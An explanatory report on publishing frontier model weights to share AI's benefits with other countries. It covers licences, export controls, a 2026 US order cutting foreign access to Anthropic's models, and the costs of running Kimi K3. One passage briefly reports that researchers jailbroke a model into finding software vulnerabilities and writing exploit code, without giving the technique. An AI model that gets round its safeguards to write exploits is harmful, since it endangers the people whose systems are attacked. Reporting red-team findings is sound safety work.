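# Releasing frontier AI model weights as an irrevocable way to share benefits with other countries

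## What model weights are, and what it means to share AI's benefits with other countries

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, and people elsewhere mostly use those models on terms the companies set. One proposal for sharing the benefits more widely is for developers to publish the weights of frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Many countries would then have copies on their own computers, and no one could take those copies away.

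### From training to a downloadable file

A large AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Text or images enter the network as numbers, each layer transforms them, and the last layer produces an output. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is slightly better. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights store whatever the model has learned about language, code or medicine.

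The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting model can fit on one ordinary hard drive. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (a model's learned numbers, nearly all of them weights), according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill about 2.8 terabytes.

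Inference means running a trained model. It doesn't change the weights, but somebody has to supply chips and electricity for every answer, so the weights are not usable on their own. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, which changes the weights. A hospital group might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or a language institute might adapt one to a minority language. This takes far less computing than pre-training. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the results of pre-training, the most expensive step, for free and can adapt the model from there.

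A model is also only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Someone who downloads only the weights has to build the other parts or find them elsewhere.

### Hosted access, open weights and open source

Developers differ in how much access they give outsiders to their models. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's leading GPT models work this way. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives as examples Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, and the models of DeepSeek and Zhipu. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for models such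 as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers also publish the training data and code.

| | Hosted access | Open weights | Full open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On the provider's servers | On any sufficiently large computer | On any sufficiently large computer |
| What users can change | Their requests, and sometimes fine-tuning that the provider permits | The weights themselves | The weights and the training process |
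| What outsiders can study | The model's outputs | Outputs and weights | Outputs, weights, training data and code |
| Whether the developer can withdraw it | Yes | No | No |

Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more in its *Open Source AI Definition*: the weights must come with the code that produced them and with information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases included the required data information. Downloadable models also vary in how open they are. NVIDIA publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models, and Meta attaches restrictive licence terms to Llama.

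A foreign government that has only a model's weights can run and adapt the model, but without the training data and code it cannot reproduce the model, check what went into it or train a successor by the same method. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, argues that open weights let people run a model but don't guarantee that they can trust it, improve it or build the next one. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on open and sovereign AI search tools, similarly concludes that an organisation that builds on someone else's open weights still depends on the original developer for everything that came before the weights.

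A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

### What countries can share, and why they might

Publishing weights is one of several ways to spread the gains from AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses "benefit sharing" to mean deliberate efforts to widen other countries' access to AI's economic and social gains. It sorts the options by what other countries receive.

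A country can share the computing power, technical talent, data and knowledge of training methods needed to develop AI. Several governments might jointly pay for computing power, much as states do for particle physics at CERN. A country can also share access to finished systems through apps, APIs or downloadable models, perhaps with subsidies or lower prices for poorer users. Or it can share money. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold.

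Open weights fall under access in this scheme, mainly as a way to cut costs. A downloadable model has no usage fee, and local developers can modify it and build cheaper applications on it. India's government has made such applications a core part of its IndiaAI programme.

Model weights can reasonably be classed as a form of access to AI, but they are also a resource for developing it. A customer who buys API access gets answers, while someone who downloads weights gets the result of an enormously expensive training run in a form that can be trained further. Like other development resources, weights are incomplete on their own. Dennis and colleagues stress that these resources depend on each other, so that data or chips bring little to a country without people who can use them.

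Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing, and the case for open release looks different under each.

The first is economic growth in poorer countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which over a year came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Free weights remove this fee, but someone still has to pay for chips and power. Permanence is less important here, because a clinic gains as much from a cheap hosted service as from a downloaded model while the service lasts. The model also doesn't always need to be near the frontier. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava by photographing a leaf, using a model that runs on their phone without a network connection.

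Permanence matters far more for technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could use their control over AI to extract concessions, as countries that control oil or financial infrastructure do now. They add that a recipient that had planned around a promised benefit could end up more vulnerable than before if the giver withdrew it. A recipient that already has a model's weights on its own machines does not face that danger with that model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on AI export controls, treats open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to closed ones. This hedge covers only models already released and does not entitle the recipient to future ones.

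A leading state may also have geopolitical motives for sharing benefits. It may want partners, export markets or wider adoption of safety standards, or it may hope to calm a race by making second place less damaging. Some of these aims rest on conditionality, which means the benefit depends on the recipient's continued conduct. For instance, a state might keep its access to a model only while it honours a safety agreement. Published weights cannot serve as this kind of inducement, because a government that refuses to sign can download them too, but they can still win users and goodwill. This lack of control makes open release attractive to someone worried about dependence and less useful to someone who wants leverage. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that influence over recipients can be seen as either a danger or an advantage.

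They also suggest that benefit sharing of any kind may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Recipients get the same file whether a company publishes weights to share benefits or to attract customers. The value of any further release therefore depends on what is already free to download.

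### When sharing a benefit means sharing power

Tse and colleagues count benefit sharing and the "diffusion of power" as a single advantage of open weights. They wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which has a stake in the matter because it publishes open-weight models. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) separates benefit sharing from the diffusion of power.

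Justen asks what the US government could offer other states in return for agreements on AI. He distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which strengthens the recipient enough to shift it. Money, electricity grids, medical technology and monitored access to advanced models would normally count as benefits. Unmonitored access to the best American models counts as power sharing. Other examples of power sharing are frontier model weights, offensive military technology and a veto over key decisions about frontier AI.

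The boundary between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurry, as Justen admits. In Justen's example, financial investment in another country is a typical benefit, but a very lucrative investment that the giver cannot revoke starts to look like power sharing. Permanence is therefore part of what makes a gift shift power. A government that can stop the supply keeps some leverage over the recipient, but it loses that leverage once it hands over something it can't take back, such as model weights.

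Justen treats revocability as one of many choices open to the giver. The giver can offer a narrow model for, say, healthcare instead of a general one, or a model that is one to three generations old. It can monitor use closely or hardly at all, filter outputs, limit speed, and provide the model through an API so that it can cut off access at any time. A provider of hosted access can keep adjusting most of these settings after a deal begins. A developer that publishes weights makes its choices once, at release. It still chooses which model to publish and how to train it, but it gives up monitoring, speed limits and withdrawal, and users can strip out the safeguards. If the giver keeps the power to revoke access, however, the recipient needs more reason to trust the giver's promise.

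Justen's framework describes one government dealing with another, so it fits a public release imperfectly. Rivals can download the files as easily as allies, so the releaser cannot choose whom it strengthens. How much power a release transfers also depends on the recipient. A state with large data centres and experienced engineers can put a trillion-parameter model to work within days, while a state with neither may gain little beyond what foreign hosting companies sell it. The quality of the model matters most. Releasing weights that are years behind the leader would barely change states' relative power, whereas a lab that published its best model would immediately give up its lead in released models.

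### How close open models are to the frontier

As of December 2026, the strongest models are closed, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka took its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time, and found the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high. The lag is the time between that closed model's release and the publication of the open weights.

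| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open ones with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 in the month since its release, because the lag grows each day until someone publishes better weights. The lag at release has not shrunk steadily either, as Meta's 2024 model was closer to the closed frontier when it came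 out than three of the four later ones were.

Other measures show a gap of roughly the same size. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, a difference in capability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the ranking Mozilla reproduces for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four open. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the distance to the best existing model is probably longer than three months.

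The weights developers release today are therefore near the frontier but seldom at it. In every case in Raschka's comparison, a closed model had reached the same score at least two months earlier. These releases are closer to Justen's option of sharing a slightly older model than to the full proposal, so experience with them is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a leading lab published its best weights.

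The gap also gives a rough estimate of how much other countries would gain from a release of weights. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5.2 on 3 December, a foreign developer already using Kimi K3.1 Pro would have gained about three months of general progress. Ergo, released two days earlier, offered the same developer no gain in overall score, though a government unwilling to rely on a Chinese model might still have welcomed it.

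## Why hosted access can be cut off and downloaded weights cannot

Foreign developers can already pay to use Claude, so publishing its weights would mainly make their access more secure.

### Where the model runs

When someone uses a hosted model, their prompt goes over the internet to the provider's servers with a key that identifies their account. The provider checks the account, filters the prompt, computes an answer on its own chips and sends back the text. The provider can therefore refuse a single request, close one account or switch off the model for everyone. Anthropic uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to screen every exchange with Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, for signs of a cyberattack. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

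With a downloaded model, the developer is involved only once. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. They take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), a little over half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot distributes them in compressed form. Over a one-gigabit connection, the download takes about three and a half hours. The user then starts a free program such as vLLM or SGLang, which loads the weights onto the user's own chips and answers prompts there. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, lists the commands. From then on, the user needs no contact with Moonshot, as Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out.

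Copies of released weights spread quickly. On the day Moonshot AI released *Kimi K3*, seven providers offered it through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to competing hosting companies. A user other than Moonshot also stores a copy on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights, in 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. Moonshot could delete its own Hugging Face page, but that would only stop downloads from that page.

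Many copies also differ from the original because users compress the model further, by storing each number less precisely, or fine-tune it. A search for files that match the original would miss these copies. Some users publish their modified versions under new names. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Rio de Janeiro's city government did so in June 2026 with a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen.

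The developer has no list of the people who hold these copies. Hugging Face can count downloads from its own servers, but it can't track what people pass on afterward. The files also have no built-in way to shut the model off. A developer could add a check that contacts its servers before the model starts, but the check would have to sit in the software that runs the weights, and users can edit or replace that software. A recall would therefore work only if every holder agreed to delete the model.

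People who use an open-weight model through somebody else's servers can still lose access. A company that uses K3 through OpenRouter has no copy of the weights and can be cut off just as a Claude customer can, but it can move to another host that runs the same weights. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, customers had no other host to move to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all resold the model through their clouds, and all three lost it too.

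### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to an official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, the Trump administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

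Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without an export licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

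The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to specific Chinese buyers. It had never before used one to block access for all foreigners.

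Officials instead told the press that the reason was another company's claim that it could "jailbreak" the model, meaning get around its safeguards. They said the administration wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic later identified the source of the claim as a report by researchers at Amazon. Their prompts had led Fable 5 to find a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

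Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

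Anthropic also tested whether Fable 5 had given the Amazon researchers anything they couldn't have gotten from other models. It reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight series, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order took away a capability that foreigners could still get from a model on their own computers.

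Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to do this. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both apply to exports, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's answer is one. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

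The government's best reply is that access might amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign lab that asks enough questions can extract some of what the model has learned. This is called distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules don't count showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

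On 18 June, a group of House members questioned the order's legal basis in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Neither the House members' letter nor the lawsuit kept the models running. Anthropic complied on the evening it received the order, and even if the order was unlawful, its customers would have had to wait for a court to restore their access.

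### Reactions abroad and the return of access

The shutdown caused uncertainty among US allies and weakened their cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The day after the shutdown, the Chinese competitor Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. Rio de Janeiro published its Qwen-based model a day later. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its new model as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls.

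Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to the order. But such models take longer than a day or two to build, so the order probably influenced the timing and marketing more than the decision to develop them. They also argue that the episode did lasting damage to trust in American AI. This is plausible, but they wrote on 1 July, the day Fable 5 came back, which was too early to measure any lasting effect.

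Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to certain "trusted partners" on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI, meanwhile, limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

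On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the US organisations and was still working with the government to extend access to partners abroad.

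Anthropic had made several concessions by then:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.
- It promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them and their safeguards before release.
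- It promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It offered staff and computing power for joint security research, and agreed to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Foreign customers had no part in this bargain, although whether and when they could use the model again depended on it. They had lost access even though Anthropic wanted to keep serving them. A promise from the company not to cut them off would not have helped, since the US government could override it.

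The episode also supports the case against releasing weights. The interruption was short, and it ended partly because Anthropic could add a new safeguard classifier for every user at once. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, foreign users would have kept the model, and neither Anthropic nor the government could have made them install the classifier.

### Whether a developer can withdraw the licence

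Having a copy of a model does not by itself give someone the right to use it. A bank or a health ministry may not want to run software without a licence, even if nobody could stop them. The licence is therefore part of what a foreign user receives, and licences vary widely.

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences that impose few conditions, and software developers have used them for decades. Moonshot adapted the MIT wording for Kimi K2, and the modified text appears in ScanCode LicenseDB as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. Moonshot wrote its own, stricter licence for Kimi K3. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* is stricter still.

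| Licence | Main conditions | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the copyright and licence notice | No provision |
| Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files | The copyright licence is "irrevocable"; the patent licence ends if the user sues over patents in the work |
| Kimi K3 | Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement; very large products must display the model's name | No provision |
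| Llama 4 | Follow Meta's acceptable-use policy; companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Meta may end it if the user breaks any term |

The hosting clause in the Kimi K3 licence applies to businesses that sell access to language models through an API or a similar service. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than a combined $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The threshold counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3, so almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it, as Interconnected notes.

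Purely internal use of K3 does not require Moonshot's consent, so a ministry with its own data centre can run it for its staff. A country that relies on commercial hosting companies is in a weaker position, because most of those companies do need consent.

Meta keeps more control. According to the clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, Meta may end the Llama licence if a user breaks any of its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The licence also requires users to obey trade laws, so a new US sanction could make someone's existing use a breach.

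Meta grants no rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals living in the European Union or companies with their main place of business there, according to ScanCode LicenseDB's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*. A developer in Lyon may be able to obtain the files but has no licence to build on them. People in the EU may still use products that others have built with the models.

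It is less clear whether a developer could cancel an MIT licence for users who have kept to its terms. In US law, permission given for free and without a contract is often revocable. But in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court recognised that open-source developers can benefit economically from their licences even when no money changes hands. A user could cite this ruling to argue that the licence is a binding contract. A user who had spent heavily because of the licence could also ask a court to hold the developer to its promise.

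These arguments come from ordinary software, and model weights may be different. Copyright protects human authorship, but a training algorithm produces the weights, so copyright may not cover them. If it doesn't, users may not need a copyright licence, and the developer would have to rely on a contract with each of them.

A developer can attach stricter terms to its next model. Moonshot's licence for K2 had mainly required large businesses to display the model's name, and Moonshot added the hosting clause for K3. People who already had K2 kept it on the old terms.

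A developer that tried to cancel a licence abroad would face practical problems too. Suppose Meta accused a Brazilian ministry of breaking the Llama licence and demanded that it delete the model. Meta would first have to find out what the ministry was running on its private servers. Copyright is territorial, so a Brazilian court would normally apply Brazilian law to copying in Brazil. Meta could sue in the United States instead, but the ministry might claim immunity as part of a foreign state, and a Brazilian court would still have to recognise the American judgment before Meta could enforce it there. The Kimi K3 licence does not specify which country's law applies.

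Licence terms give a developer very little power over a foreign government but some power over large international companies, such as multinational banks, because these companies have offices and money in countries where the developer can sue.

### What governments can still do after publication

The US government has more power over weights before a developer publishes them than afterward. The export rules control the "release" of technology to foreigners, and the Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone a model's weights probably counts as a release, unlike giving them a chatbot's answers. So the Commerce Department would have had a stronger case if Anthropic had been about to send Fable 5's weights abroad.

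The same rules largely stop applying once weights are public, because they exclude "published" technology, meaning technology made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used. The control exempted published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

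According to the same article, models such as Llama and Qwen automatically qualify as published. That seems clear for a model under the MIT licence but less clear for Llama, because Meta attaches conditions to redistribution and a determined regulator might argue that these count as restrictions on passing the model on.

The government could also rewrite the exclusion. New rules would bind American companies, but a university in Jakarta that had already downloaded a model would still have it. The White House has so far not restricted released models. Its 2026 framework for testing advanced models sets up voluntary cooperation before release but does not restrict open models afterward, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

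#### Banning downloads

Some US officials want to keep Chinese weights out of the United States. Kimi K3's debut in July 2026 revived earlier proposals, including one to put Chinese labs on the Entity List, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods and technology without a licence. Axios reports that listing the labs would effectively cut off US access to their models. But the list formally restricts what Americans send to a company, so it is poorly suited to stopping them from downloading a public file from one.

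A 2019 executive order on foreign information technology fits better, because it targets imports. It rests on a sanctions law that bars the president from restricting "informational materials" such as books and films, and a challenger to a ban could argue that weights belong in that category. They could also argue that the US constitution protects weights as speech, though Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. A general ban on downloading would therefore be open to serious legal challenge in the United States, but a country with weaker protection for speech might not face this obstacle.

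A ban on downloaded models would be hard to enforce anywhere. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* concludes that a US ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because people can run the models on private machines. Lawfare reports that more than 230 technology companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, have warned the US government against broad restrictions on open models. Zhou's (2026) *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* reports that by October 2026 the government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation.

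#### Hosting, chips and public contracts

Governments are more likely to succeed when they target the companies and equipment that people need to use a model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

The Trump administration considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Few companies would accept that risk, so many Americans without large computers of their own would lose access. People elsewhere could turn to foreign hosts. Similarly, if the government forced Hugging Face to remove the files for Moonshot's Kimi model, Moonshot could still distribute them through ModelScope, a Chinese site.

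Chips give the US government more influence abroad. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a data centre to have a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies operating there. Its stated aim is to stop China from getting around existing chip controls. The rule does not single out open-weight models, but it affects what people can do with them. Rio de Janeiro keeps its Qwen-based model whatever the US government decides, but a Brazilian company that wants the newest American chips to run it may now need the supplier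 to obtain a US licence.

Governments can also refuse to buy products that use certain models. A bill introduced in the House in October 2026 would stop US federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would go further for the Department of Defense, covering models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and any models that others derive from them by fine-tuning, compression or distillation. Neither had become law when Zhou described them in October. Such rules would not delete existing copies, but they would give software companies that want federal contracts good reason to stop using Qwen. The rule on derived models could be hard to enforce, because a supplier may not know, or may not disclose, which model its product started from.

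Open release is irrevocable in practice for a foreign government that stores the weights and owns the computers to run them. The government's legal right to use the model is nearly as secure under Apache 2.0, probably secure under MIT, and conditional under Meta's licence. A country that holds the files but rents computers abroad can still lose the ability to run the model.

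## What a country needs to run and adapt a model it has downloaded

A government that has downloaded a model still needs computers to run it, people to maintain them and money for both. Kimi K3 is a useful example near the frontier because several companies have published what they needed to run it.

### How many chips Kimi K3 needs

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in the accelerators' own fast memory, so the size of the weights sets a minimum number of chips.

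That size depends on how many bits (binary digits) the developer uses to store each weight. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and eight bits make one byte. Nvidia's widely used H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which gives these minimums:

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 70 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |

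Moonshot published K3 with an average of about 4.5 bits per weight. Most weights use 4 bits, but some parts of the model, including the layers that relate words to one another, use 16. At this size, the file takes up 1.56 terabytes and the model needs at least 20 H100s. There is no 16-bit original to download because Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights from the start of fine-tuning, according to Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs.

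K3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 896 separate groups of weights, called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It therefore calculates with only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. This saves computing time but not memory, because the model may use any of the experts for the next token.

Twenty H100s are still too few in practice, because the chips need extra memory for the text they are working on and the software has to divide the model evenly among them. In the method described in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from Hyperstack, another GPU rental company, the number of chips must divide both 96 and 7,168, two dimensions of K3's internal layout. The largest such number is 32, and the next largest, 16, leaves too little memory for the weights, so this method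 needs 32 H100s.

Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s across four machines the day after K3's release. A single user got only 5.8 tokens per second, roughly reading speed. Hyperstack attributed the low speed partly to the ordinary network cables between the machines and partly to the H100, which cannot calculate directly with K3's 4-bit numbers.

Newer chips do much better. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the whole model just fits on a single machine with eight of them, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). On 16 chips of the same generation, the vLLM team reached 118 tokens per second for one user. Adding a small helper model, which drafts several tokens at once for K3 to check, raised this to 370.

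A machine with eight B300s is enough to test K3 or serve a small office. Runpod's guide limits each conversation on such a machine to 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of what K3 can handle, to leave memory for other users. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for a full service.

### Renting chips or paying for answers

Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks what cloud companies charge for these chips. At the median on-demand prices for November 2026, the set-ups above would cost:

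| Set-up | Combined memory | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | 2.3 terabytes | $75 | $0.65 million |
| 32 H100s | 2.6 terabytes | $125 | $1.1 million |
| 16 B200s | 3.1 terabytes | $128 | $1.1 million |
| 64 B300s | 18.4 terabytes | $596 | $5.2 million |

Customers who commit in advance pay less. The median reserved price for a B300 was $5.02 an hour, compared with $9.32 without a commitment, which would lower the cost of 64 of them to about $2.8 million a year. But the chips can be hard to get. Only 10% of the B300 listings showed confirmed availability.

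A country could instead pay Moonshot for each answer. Moonshot's API costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If a typical question has 2,000 tokens and the answer 1,000, each exchange costs about two cents. The $650,000 that eight B300s cost for a year would pay for about 85,000 such exchanges a day for that year.

A lightly tuned server can't compete with those prices. Lambda, a cloud company, ran K3 on 16 B200s with 32 requests at a time. In an hour, the chips processed about 4.3 million input tokens and generated about 1.1 million output tokens. Moonshot would charge roughly $29 for that work, less than a quarter of the $128 it costs to rent the chips for an hour.

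A busy, well-tuned server can be cheaper than the API. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured about 6,100 tokens per second per chip on coding tasks, counting both input and output. At November's on-demand rent, that costs about $0.43 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis gives a cost of $0.10 to $0.14 because it assumes rents of $3 an hour or less.

For the same kind of work, Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million tokens for input it has already processed. If 90% of the input is repeated, which Moonshot says is typical for coding, the average price is $0.57 per million input tokens, plus the charge for output. The rented server would therefore be cheaper if it stayed busy, but its cost would double to about $0.85 if it sat idle half the time.

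Few ministries will keep a server that busy day and night, so running K3 themselves would cost most of them more than paying per token. In return, they would get access that Moonshot can't cut off, and they could keep confidential documents on their own machines. Runpod sells both options and recommends paying per token for most moderate workloads.

A country that rents its chips is also exposed to price rises, even though the weights are free. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of renting an H100 chip had risen 40% by spring 2026 as demand for AI services surged.

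### Compressed copies and smaller models

Compressing the model further could cut these costs, but it would make the calculations less exact. K3 has little room left for this because Moonshot already published it at about 4 bits per weight. Runpod mentions a "1-bit" copy from the company Unsloth that still takes up 594 gigabytes. Eight H100s could hold it, but they would have only 46 gigabytes left for users' text. A ministry would also have to test whether such a heavily compressed copy still did its job, particularly in languages that were rare in the training data.

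A smaller model saves far more. One with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a single H100, which costs about $34,000 a year to rent. It will contain less factual knowledge than K3 and fail at more of the difficult tasks, but a government that wants to sort letters or translate forms may not need K3's extra abilities.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, argues that national AI plans may depend on knowing which tasks a "good enough" model can do and which need a frontier model. Governments often haven't worked this out. If a good enough model can do most of what a country needs, publishing the weights of the best model would add little to what that country can already download.

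### Staff, data and electricity

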